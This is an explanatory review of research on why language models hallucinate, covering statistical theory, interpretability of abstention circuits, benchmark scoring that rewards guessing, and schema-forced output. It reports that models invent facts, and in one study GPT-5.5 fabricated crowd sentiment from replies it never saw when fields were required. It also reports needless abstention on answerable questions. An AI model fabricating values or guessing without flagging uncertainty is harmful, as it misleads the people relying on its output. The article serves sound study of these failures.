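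Developers therefore have to move the model away from its training distribution, so that it abstains when it lacks a fact, rather than just as often as people do. Post-training can do this, and Kalai and Vempala note that it has reduced hallucinations but made models less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues argue, however, that tests rewarding guesses hinder further progress.

### Facts that appear more than once

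If every fact of some kind appears several times in the corpus, the singleton rate is zero and the theorem does not imply any errors. Country capitals all appear several times, and models rarely get them wrong.

Kalai and Vempala expected most publications to appear more than once in the training data, because researchers want people to notice their work. Even an article that nobody cites is often listed on the author's CV, a university website and several indexes. They therefore saw no statistical need for a model to invent references, except for very recent articles. They suggested that models might do so because their capacity is limited and their weights have to hold a great deal besides article titles. Kalai and colleagues suspect that neural networks represent publications poorly, and point out that a database of titles built from the same training data would be more reliable.

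Invented citations of well-known works therefore need a different explanation from invented birthdays. One possible explanation is that models learn poorly from few examples. The ideal model in the theorem memorises a fact after seeing it once, but the small transformer that Zucchet and colleagues trained needed many repetitions. The singleton rate may also vary between the fields of a reference. Many CVs and indexes might list an article's title without its page range, so the title can be common in the corpus while the page range is rare.

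The Is-It-Valid inequality also covers errors that come from a poor model. An old trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, so it can't use a "She" or "He" earlier in the sentence to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "was completely out of". If half the sentences have "She" and half have "He", the model makes errors at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

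Letter counting has a similar cause. DeepSeek-V3 receives "DEEPSEEK" as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which hide most of the letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, spells the word out and counts the Ds correctly. Better reasoning can fix a miscount this way, but it can't recover a birthday that was never in the training data and can't be inferred from anything else.

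### Tests on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on data whose singleton rate they could control. They started with bigram models, which predict each item only from the one before it. Each training statement was a row from a film database, listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. A model could produce a false row by combining parts of true ones, for example by pairing a film with another film's director.

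Miao and Kearns drew 10,000 training rows at a time, varying how unevenly the facts were repeated. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false rows the models generated rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to about 50%. This is half as steep as the singleton rate alone would suggest, but the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the singleton rate. The exact relationship changed with the type and size of model, so the results support the direction of the theory better than its numbers.

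They then fine-tuned four older transformers, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies. Models trained on sets with fewer singletons again hallucinated less, and they learned faster.

If calibration forces a model to make errors, making it less calibrated might help. To test this, Miao and Kearns repeated 5% of the examples ten times during the last third of training. In the smaller T5 model, at a singleton rate of about 28%, hallucinations fell by roughly 40%. In the GPT-2 models, repeating examples late in training increased hallucinations, while repeating them early reduced hallucinations by 8–10%. Repeating them at both stages made little or no difference in any model.

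The 40% reduction applies to statements the model produced without being asked a question. A model can improve on this measure by repeating familiar facts more often, without learning new ones. When Miao and Kearns asked the T5 model for particular facts, its accuracy was about the same as before the repetition, whereas ordinary training continued to improve accuracy slowly. They also warn that the repeated facts might appear where they don't belong.

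### Is hallucination inevitable?

Despite the title of their paper, "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate", Kalai and Vempala write that their result "should *not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable". Kalai and colleagues give as a counterexample a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, which could answer what these cover and respond "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be useless for most of what people ask chatbots to do.

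Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid errors just by giving up calibration. They define innovation as the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and very few are. Most of what a model says beyond its training data is then probably false, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data can't remove these errors as long as the model keeps producing new statements. However, the assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true fails for facts that follow a pattern. A model that correctly adds two numbers it has never seen together produces a new statement without making an error.

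In a model of learning by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, an opponent secretly picks a "language", an infinite set of valid strings, from a known collection and reveals its strings one by one. After each, an algorithm has to produce a valid string that the opponent hasn't yet shown. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that if the languages in the collection can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, some algorithm will eventually stop making errors. But there is no limit on how long this can take, and their algorithm sometimes covers only a vanishing share of the language.

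Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, extended this to uncountable collections of languages and to algorithms that never stop making errors but make them at a limited rate. For any error rate above zero, they found a collection for which an algorithm can achieve that rate but none can achieve a lower one. For one collection, the opponent can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a valid string. For another, an algorithm can eventually stop making errors, but no algorithm can cover more than a vanishing share of the language, however many errors it makes. These results concern specially constructed collections and infinitely long runs, so they can't be used to predict how often a chatbot will get a page number wrong.

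In *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, Karpowicz (2025) proves that when a network's internal parts compete over the same fact, no way of combining them can satisfy four desirable conditions at once, including truthful reporting and no more confidence than the parts justify. Karpowicz stresses that this doesn't apply to every model or question. The proof also doesn't show that the answer is false, since an overconfident answer can be correct.

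The most sweeping claim, from computability theory, is that every language model hallucinates on infinitely many inputs. This is a 2024 theorem by Xu and colleagues, which Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) restate and strengthen in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. Theorems like this rest on a diagonal argument. Suppose we number all possible programs and all possible questions, and define the correct answer to question $n$ as some text that none of the first $n$ programs gives. Program 5 is then wrong on question 5 and every later one, and every other program is likewise wrong from its own number onwards. Because these correct answers are chosen specifically to make every program wrong, the theorem has little to do with birthdays or citations.

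Suzuki and colleagues add that infinitely many failures can still be rare. If a model failed only on questions longer than a million characters, it would fail on infinitely many questions, but hardly anyone would ask one. They prove that a suitable training method and enough good data can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as desired. For facts that follow no pattern, though, the corpus would have to contain nearly every answer people will ask for, and its singleton rate would then be close to zero too.

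## Why does a model answer when it has signs that it does not know?

Several models have internal signals that could help them abstain when they lack a fact. Some distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and others distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. These signals often fail to stop the model from answering, because a familiar name can trigger the wrong signal or because the right signal is too weak. Developers also have little incentive to strengthen them, since most tests they use to compare models give no credit for abstaining.

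### Familiar and unfamiliar names

At each layer, a transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers. Researchers treat the list as a point in a space with many dimensions, and a direction in that space is a pattern that the list can contain more or less strongly. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for directions that mark whether a model knows the person or thing in a prompt, mainly in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

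The researchers first tested the models on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite each list of numbers as a sum of a few directions chosen from thousands. They scored each direction by how much more often it was active on one group of names than on the other. For example, a direction active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85.

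The best directions were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of name. One was active on Michael Jordan and the film "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The second direction was also more active on songs released after the models' training data ended.

To find out whether these directions affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added them to the model's internal state:

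$$x_{\text{new}}=x+\alpha d$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers for a token, $d$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Adding the unknown-name direction made the 2-billion-parameter chat model abstain on almost all of 100 questions about unknown names and decline to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name direction made it abstain slightly less often, and in one case it invented an answer about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

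The added vectors were about twice as large as the model's own state, so this experiment alone doesn't show that the directions matter in ordinary use. A second experiment gives better evidence that they do. When the researchers altered the weights so that no layer could write the unknown-name direction, the model abstained much less often.

The researchers found both directions in the base model, which had only been pretrained, but the same directions controlled whether the chat model declined to answer. Pretraining apparently produced a way to recognise names, which post-training then connected to the response "I don't know". The unknown-name direction also interferes with recall by reducing later layers' attention to the name.

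### Abstaining by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They approximated its feed-forward layers with 30 million features, which are directions that often correspond to something recognisable, such as a sport. They then followed which features activated or suppressed which others.

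The model completed the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a chat, its reply was an apology that it could find no definitive record of such a person. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features whatever the question, so the model declines to answer by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen that default. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

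Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing the features directly. Activating the known-answer features in the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, and once chess. Suppressing them in the Jordan question sometimes made it produce words such as "Underspecified".

The same mechanism can produce a wrong citation. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not co-write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, the model answered that it could not confidently name one.

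Several of the known-answer features were active in the Karpathy question, though more weakly than in the Jordan question. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model abstained. The model probably recognised the name, which switched off its default of abstaining even though it couldn't recall a paper. Once it had started to answer, a famous paper on the right subject was a plausible guess.

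Recognising a name is poor evidence of knowing a particular fact about it. Under Ferrando and colleagues' definition, a name counts as known if the model gets two facts about it right, even if it gets the others wrong. References are especially prone to this problem because a famous paper can have an obscure page range.

In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) asked 36 models about 4,685 people and things, and counted a model as recognising one only if it stated a correct, specific fact that it couldn't have guessed. On average, 92% of the models recognised a named machine-learning method, 40% recognised a working researcher, and 10% recognised someone listed as an author on the DeepSeek-V3 report. A model could therefore easily recognise the title of a technical report without knowing who wrote it. Asking a model what it knows may not help much, because Li and Shi found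 that models' assessments of their own knowledge reflect how prominent a name is in training text generally, not what that particular model can recall.

The account of Claude 3.5 Haiku is incomplete. Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline to answer about Michael Jordan, and most of the changes that did work had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues say that their tracing method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are cases where it worked.

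### Measuring the choice to answer

The Karpathy example is a single case, but *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often signals of this kind fail in ten chat models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. It uses 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. The unanswerable questions in the first benchmark have no definitive answer. Those in the second come with a passage that seems relevant but doesn't contain the answer, and those in the third come with a set of documents that is missing a necessary one.

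The researchers divided each model's vocabulary into tokens that begin an abstention, such as the start of "Unsure" or "Insufficient evidence", and all other tokens. Just before the model writes its first token, they compare the highest score in each group:

$$\Delta(x)=z_{c^*}(x)-z_{a^*}(x)$$

For a question $x$, the margin $\Delta(x) = z_{c^*} - z_{a^*}$ is the score of the leading token that begins an answer minus the score of the leading token that begins an abstention. The model favours answering if the margin is zero or more. For one unanswerable question, the margin in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was 3.25. Under the standard formula that turns scores into probabilities, this made the leading answer token about $e^{3.25}$, or 26, times as probable as the leading abstention token. The sign of the margin matched whether the models answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

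The margin tends to be higher for answerable questions than for unanswerable ones. Nguyen and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. Chance would give 0.5. The average over the 30 combinations of model and benchmark was 0.811, with a range from 0.640 to 0.913. Even so, the margin favoured answering on 27% of unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to 41% for the worst, Gemma 3 4B.

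Nguyen and colleagues call this a failure of control rather than knowledge, because the model answers despite having information that the question is unanswerable. But an AUROC of 0.811 is well short of 1, so the signal must have been misleading in some of these cases. Better use of the available information would still have prevented some errors. A small classifier that read the relevant parts of the network separately made the right decision 81% of the time, 12 percentage points more often than the models' own margins did.

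### Early commitment, late correction

Each layer adds its output to a running total, so the researchers could split the margin into contributions from individual parts of the network:

$$\Delta(x)=\kappa(x)+\sum_k v_k(x)$$

The sum runs over every feed-forward layer and every attention head. An attention layer has several heads, which work in parallel. A positive $v_k$ pushes the model towards answering and a negative one pushes it towards abstaining. The term $\kappa$ contains a few remaining terms.

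To find the parts that matter, Nguyen and colleagues gave each part of the model a dial between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on) and left the weights unchanged. They adjusted the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They also added pressure to turn every dial down and, separately, pressure to turn every dial up. They called a part commitment-promoting if it stayed on despite the first pressure, and abstention-promoting if it stayed off despite the second. These parts together form the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which is typically about 5% of the heads and feed-forward layers.

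The parts of the network that promote answering tend to come earlier. Over roughly the first 80% of the layers, the push towards answering builds up even on unanswerable questions that the model ends up declining. On those questions, the later layers then push sharply towards abstaining. On the questions that the model wrongly answers, the push towards answering continues until about 90% of the way through, and the correction that follows is too small. For example, if the earlier parts add 9 to the margin in favour of answering and the later ones subtract 6, the model still answers with a margin of 3. Nguyen and colleagues call this pattern "accumulate-yet-undercorrect".

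Researchers tested this by multiplying the outputs of the model parts that promote abstention and of those that promote commitment to an answer. Strengthening the abstention-promoting parts by factors of up to 3 cut the share of unanswerable questions that the model answered from 30% to 20%. At much higher factors, strengthening the commitment-promoting parts almost eliminated abstentions on answerable questions, but strengthening the abstention-promoting parts never eliminated answers to unanswerable ones, even at a factor of 1,000.

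Removing the commitment-promoting parts mostly made models switch from abstaining to answering, even though those parts push toward answering. A part is selected for how differently it contributes to answerable and unanswerable questions, whether it promotes or suppresses commitment. The commitment-promoting parts therefore also help the network distinguish the two kinds of question, and removing them lowered the average AUROC by 0.17.

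The models also made the opposite mistake about as often, abstaining on 32% of answerable questions. The change that cut wrong answers to 20% raised these unnecessary abstentions to 42%. Because the models often erred in both directions, the study doesn't show a general preference for answering.

### What a guess is worth

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because of how developers test them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns zero. Even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than "I don't know". On 100 questions where its best guess has a 10% chance of being right, a model that guesses can expect 10 points and 90 errors, while one that abstains gets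 no points and makes no errors.

A penalty for errors changes this. In Kalai and colleagues' proposal, each question comes with a stated confidence threshold $t$, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score for answering is then

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. The table gives the expected score for answering at four thresholds. Abstaining always scores zero.

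| Chance of being right | No penalty ($t=0$) | Penalty 1 ($t=0.5$) | Penalty 3 ($t=0.75$) | Penalty 9 ($t=0.9$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, grades on a ten-point scale, where "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 points and a fair answer containing invented facts might get 5 or 6. Some developers do report scores that penalise errors. For example, Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

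Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They first asked the questions without mentioning scoring, then told the models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure.

| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
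| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When scoring wasn't mentioned, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but made nearly four times as many errors. If each error had lost a point, GPT-5-mini would have averaged −0.05 points per question and o4-mini −0.56. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and overtook o4-mini on accuracy. Its share of correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong ones by 55.9, so only about 9% of its extra guesses were right. That is close to the 10% chance in the example above, and GPT-5-mini had been right to decline these guesses by default.

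The calculation shows what a test rewards, but it does not show that tests made the models guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, algorithms and finished models partly by test scores, which seems likely. But their experiments compare existing models and different instructions, rather than training one model under two scoring rules. GPT-5-mini's 63% abstention rate also shows that developers can release a cautious model even when accuracy tests penalise it.

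### Telling the explanations apart

Missing knowledge, failed control and rewarded guessing partly answer different questions. Missing knowledge explains why a guess is wrong, but not why the model guesses. Researchers can separate it from the other two explanations by changing something else while the model's knowledge stays the same, as in the following examples. Claude 3.5 Haiku either guessed or abstained when asked about Michael Batkin, depending on whether the prompt was a chat or bare text. It abstained on Karpathy when researchers suppressed a few features, and an instruction about scoring was enough to make GPT-5-mini guess.

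Failed control is harder to distinguish from rewarded guessing. If a model guesses only because it answers as if errors carried no penalty, it should become suitably cautious when told that they do. Kalai and colleagues tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using instructions equivalent to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. The models abstained more as the penalty rose. At a penalty of 1, the instructions raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

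Incentives stated in the prompt therefore explain some, but not all, of the guessing. The rest could come from poor estimates of confidence, or from a habit of answering that training has made hard to change with an instruction. Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that useful information can also get lost between the middle of a network and its output. But their models were much smaller, and they studied questions that were unanswerable from the material given, whereas a request for an article's page range has an answer that the model may not know.

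The failed control and rewarded guessing explanations could also both be true, if training that rewards guesses leaves the late correction too weak. Researchers could test this directly by training copies of one model under different scoring rules and comparing their margins.

### Where current models stand

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, reports both accuracy and a hallucination rate. The hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining:

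$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{abstained}}$$

*Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a blog post on arrowtsx.dev, relays the firm's hallucination rates for June 2026. They were 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The website Live in the Future gives GPT-5.5's accuracy as 57%. If GPT-5.5 hallucinated on 86% of the remaining 43%, it would have answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and abstained on only 6%.

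The most recent results include a much lower rate of 4.2%, which Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on version 1.1 of the test, from November. It was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. If the model answered exactly 45% correctly, it would have been wrong on about 2% of all questions and abstained on about 53%. The June figures predate this version, so better models may not explain the entire difference.

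A model can keep its hallucination rate low by rarely answering, and it can have high accuracy even if it constantly guesses. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on accuracy in the same version. That ranking gives no credit for abstentions, so it can't show which of the two is more likely to invent an answer.

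These tests also let a model decline a whole question. A model that can give an article's author and title correctly but not its pages would have to abstain on the pages and fill in the other fields.

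## Do required fields and fixed formats cause invention?

A required field with no option to leave it blank can make a model invent a value that it would decline to give in prose. In the clearest case, changing only the output format raised the share of answers that GPT-5.5 invented from 2% to 100%. If the source contains the answer, a fixed format usually matters much less, and researchers disagree about whether it lowers accuracy at all.

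### Schemas and masking

Programs that use a model's output usually need it in a fixed format, most often JSON, in which each value follows the name of its field. A schema lists the fields in that format, gives the type of each one, such as text or a whole number, and marks some as required. It can also include closed-choice fields, which accept only values from a fixed list. Developers can put the schema in the prompt as a request or enforce it with constrained decoding.

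In constrained decoding, software works out before each token which tokens could come next without breaking the schema. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to one again:

$$q(v)=\frac{p(v)\,\mathbf{1}[v\in A]}{\sum_{u\in A}p(u)}$$

Here $p(v)$ is the probability the model assigns to token $v$, $A$ is the set of allowed tokens, and $q(v)$ is the probability the software uses to choose a token. The term $\mathbf{1}[v\in A]$ is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for any other.

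Suppose a program prompts a language model for the public's reaction to a social media post, but the replies are missing. For simplicity, assume each possible value is one token.

| Value | Model's own probability | Schema allows only positive, negative or mixed | Schema also allows "insufficient evidence" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient evidence | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Mixed | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
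| Positive | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Negative | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

When a narrower schema leaves out the option to abstain, a model that would have abstained nine times out of ten writes "mixed" half the time, and the output doesn't show that it would usually have abstained. Adding an escape value, such as "I can't tell", lets the model give the honest answer again.

The software can distort the result further because it masks one token at a time. Suppose the model writes letter by letter, and its preferred answer is "no evidence", again with a probability of 0.90. It starts with "n" 92% of the time. The narrower schema allows "n" because "negative" begins with it, but the next letter must then be "e", so the model writes "negative" 92% of the time instead of 20%. Real tokens are mostly longer than one letter, so different answers are less likely to share a first token.

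Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that masking can't make a correct answer less likely if the schema allows that answer and the prompt stays the same. The probability of the correct answer $y^*$ becomes

$$q(y^*)=\frac{p(y^*)}{Z_1 Z_2\cdots Z_T}$$

where $Z_t$ is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step $t$. No $Z_t$ is above 1, so the division can only raise the probability or leave it unchanged. But if the correct response is that there is no evidence, and the schema has no place for it, its probability is zero and the proof doesn't apply.

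### One question in three formats

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested this situation with 40 invented social media posts on subjects such as health claims and finance. Each post came with its numbers of likes and replies, for example 12,400 and 870, but not the text of any reply. Any description of what people thought was therefore an invention. Usman asked 13 models about the reaction in three formats:

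- two to four sentences of prose
- JSON with escape values, which were "insufficient_evidence" in closed-choice fields and null, JSON's blank, elsewhere
- JSON with required fields and no escape, including a closed-choice sentiment, a minimum number of themes and a representative reaction

Nine of the models were open-weight (anyone can download them) and had 0.8 to 26 billion parameters. The table shows the share of trials in which each model invented a reaction. Each cell covers 40 trials, except for Claude Opus 4.8 in the two JSON formats, where each covers 53.

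| Model | Prose | JSON with escape values | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Seven other open-weight models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

With required fields, GPT-5.5 reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never seen. Ten of the 13 models invented a reaction every time. Haiku never did, because it refused all 40 requests and explained in prose why it could not fill in the fields honestly. Opus refused 39 of 53. A program expecting JSON would treat these honest refusals as a crash.

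Format clearly affected only a few models. Eight of the nine open-weight models already invented a reaction in more than 80% of their prose answers, so the schema could not raise that rate much. Sonnet invented slightly less in JSON than in prose. GPT-5.5 showed a clear reversal, and Gemma 4 e4B showed a smaller one. Usman writes that all nine open-weight models ignore the escape values, but Gemma 4 26B abstained in 40% of trials when it had them.

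Masking can't explain GPT-5.5's inventions, because in this part of the experiment the schema was only a request in the prompt. The model could have refused, as Haiku did. It also abstained every time the schema had an escape value, so it evidently detected that the replies were missing.

Usman then enforced the schema through constrained decoding on five open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models invented a reaction in 98–100% of trials without an escape value and in 100% of trials with one. In 203 trials (the table in the paper adds up to 200), no model used the escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction, though they used it 12 times for a fourth field, the level of controversy.

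Usman concludes that the models detect the escape token but don't use it wherever it would replace an answer. The counts don't establish this, because all five models also invented reactions in at least 82% of their prose answers, so they may have had no signal that the replies were missing. Only two of the five models produced the 12 uses. Measuring the escape token's probability in each field would help to separate the two explanations. If it were second only to the invented value, and close to it, the model would have had some signal to abstain. If it were near zero, the model probably had none.

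Firmly telling models not to infer sentiment did little to reduce invention when fields were required. In an earlier version of the task, the instruction cut inventions in prose from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it made no difference to GPT-5.5 or three of the other five models. The invention rate of Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, fell from 100% to zero because it returned null in every field, and Opus seldom invented anything even without the instruction. Usman ran only ten trials per model for this comparison.

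### Where a disclaimer fits

The second test used 20 customer support tickets. Each listed details such as priority and the number of earlier contacts, but included none of the customer's words, only a note that nobody had transcribed the call. GPT-5.5 invented nothing when it answered in prose or in JSON with escape values, but it invented something for all 20 tickets when the fields were required.

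The model's behavior depended on the type of field. It filled in the closed-choice field for the customer's sentiment every time, for instance with "frustrated" for a high-priority ticket with three earlier contacts. It never invented the required quotation, because that field accepted any text and the model wrote "no quote available". It invented items in the list of complaints for 3 of 20 tickets. Unlike a text field, a closed-choice field such as a grade on a fixed scale has no room for a disclaimer. A prompt that requires a complete citation may similarly push a model that doesn't know the page numbers to invent them.

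"Frustrated" is a weaker example of invention than a made-up quotation. A customer who has called three times before may well be frustrated, and a human clerk might choose the same value. But the value is still a guess, and the finished record looks the same as one based on the customer's own words.

The three Claude models never invented anything about a customer. Under the required schema, Haiku and Sonnet refused all 20 tickets. Opus returned JSON in its own format, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason, which a program could still read. When the transcript was present, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every required field correctly, so their responses without it were due to the missing evidence and not to avoidance of the form.

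Sonnet invented a crowd's mood in 90% of trials but never invented a customer's. Usman suggests that safety training may treat inventing one person's words as more harmful than summarising a crowd. The ticket schema also has a field for a verbatim quotation, which makes the missing transcript harder to overlook. Whatever the reason, how often a model invents content on one kind of form is poor evidence of how often it will do so on another.

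PhantomFill has a single author and uses invented English-language data from two domains. Even 40 inventions in 40 trials could come from a true rate of about 91%. A language model judged the prose, while a program scored the JSON. Usman reached the commercial models through coding tools that may add their own instructions. These weaknesses matter for small differences between models, but they could hardly explain a change from 2% to 100%.

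Models make similar errors on real documents. *Scaling Open-Weight Large Language Models for Hydropower Regulatory Information Extraction* (2025) reports that models with up to 3 billion parameters had a recall of 0.929 to 1.000 but a precision of 0.151 to 0.432. They found nearly every value present, but most of the values they returned were wrong. The paper attributes this to models supplying plausible values when a document has none. In *ExtractBench*, Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) describe inventing a value for a blank field as the characteristic failure on dense forms.

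Developers sometimes instruct the model to enter a false value. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting information from images, does this in its prompt for required fields whose value is missing from the image. If the schema has no default, the prompt instructs the model to enter a placeholder such as "#" in a text field and the first option in a closed-choice field. Readers will recognise "#" as a blank, but the first option looks like a real answer.

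*Beyond Logprobs* (2026) describes an extraction system designed on the assumption that required fields can lead a model to invent values. The system reads each document twice. In one reading, the model has to fill every field, and in the other it lists whatever relevant values it finds. A value that appears only in the first reading gets a lower confidence score.

### Fields that have an answer

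Models also put wrong values into valid formats when the input contains the right value. For *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a question, a schema and a source containing the answer. The sources were 5,000 sets of text passages, 209 scanned documents and 115 meeting transcripts, all converted to text so that the test would not depend on processing images or audio.

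Every model produced valid output more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. GPT-5.4's output for the text passages was almost always valid, but the whole record was correct only 49% of the time. In one meeting, the participants gave a product's target age as 15 to 35, but a model wrote 25 to 35. The best accuracy was 83% on text passages, 67% on scanned documents and 24% on meetings.

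The scoring makes these numbers look worse than they are. Values had to match the reference exactly, so "United States" was marked wrong where the reference had "American", and a correct list in a different order lost points. An output that broke the schema scored zero on every value. But changing 15 to 25 is an error under any scoring rule.

To test whether enforcement affects accuracy, Singh and colleagues reran the meeting transcripts on three models with the provider's schema enforcement switched on. Invalid outputs score zero, so dividing a model's accuracy by its share of valid outputs gives a rough estimate of its accuracy on valid outputs, shown in the last column.

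| Model | Valid outputs, before and after enforcement | Correct values, before and after | Correct values in valid outputs, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 95.6% | 23.7% → 27.0% | 27.6% → 28.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% → 86.9% | 19.0% → 21.2% | 24.6% → 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% → 80.8% | 18.0% → 17.3% | 20.7% → 21.4% |

Enforcing the format changed how many outputs were valid but hardly changed how often their values were right. The test was small and covered only the hardest of the three kinds of source.

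### Does enforcing a format lower accuracy?

Other researchers found larger effects, in both directions. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) built a separate benchmark, also called *ExtractBench*, from 35 PDF documents and schemas with 12 to 369 fields. Six commercial models produced valid output in 107 of 210 attempts when the schema was in the prompt, but in only 77 when the providers enforced it. Most of the drop occurred because providers rejected a schema before the model had written anything. The résumé schema worked in 26 of 42 attempts when it was in the prompt and in none when it was enforced. No model produced valid output in either mode for the 369-field schema, which covers company filings.

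When the output format was enforced, GPT-5's accuracy on credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0%, while GPT-5.2's accuracy on research papers rose from 6.2% to 51.0%. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that following a complex format may compete with attention to the document. But the test used only ten credit agreements and six papers, and every field of an invalid output counts as wrong, so one or two failed documents can change these percentages a lot.

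The starkest loss comes from Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, which covers models with up to 3 billion parameters. Ray had Qwen2.5-1.5B turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. When the prompt requested the format, 91.5% of the entries were correct, compared with 48.0% under constrained decoding, though all the entries were valid in both cases. In 102 of the 104 failures under constrained decoding, the only error was the meeting's length. For one 30-minute meeting, the model entered 180 minutes, which a calendar program would accept.

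Ray's explanation is that small models have little capacity to spare for formatting. But copying "30" from a prompt shouldn't take much capacity, and the schema allowed it. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues' proof covers only one exact sequence of tokens, so it doesn't rule out such a loss. A program that checks JSON ignores spacing and the order of fields, but constrained decoding may require a particular spacing and order. The mask could have forced the model into a layout it would not otherwise have used, where its predictions were worse. Ray's results don't show whether this happened.

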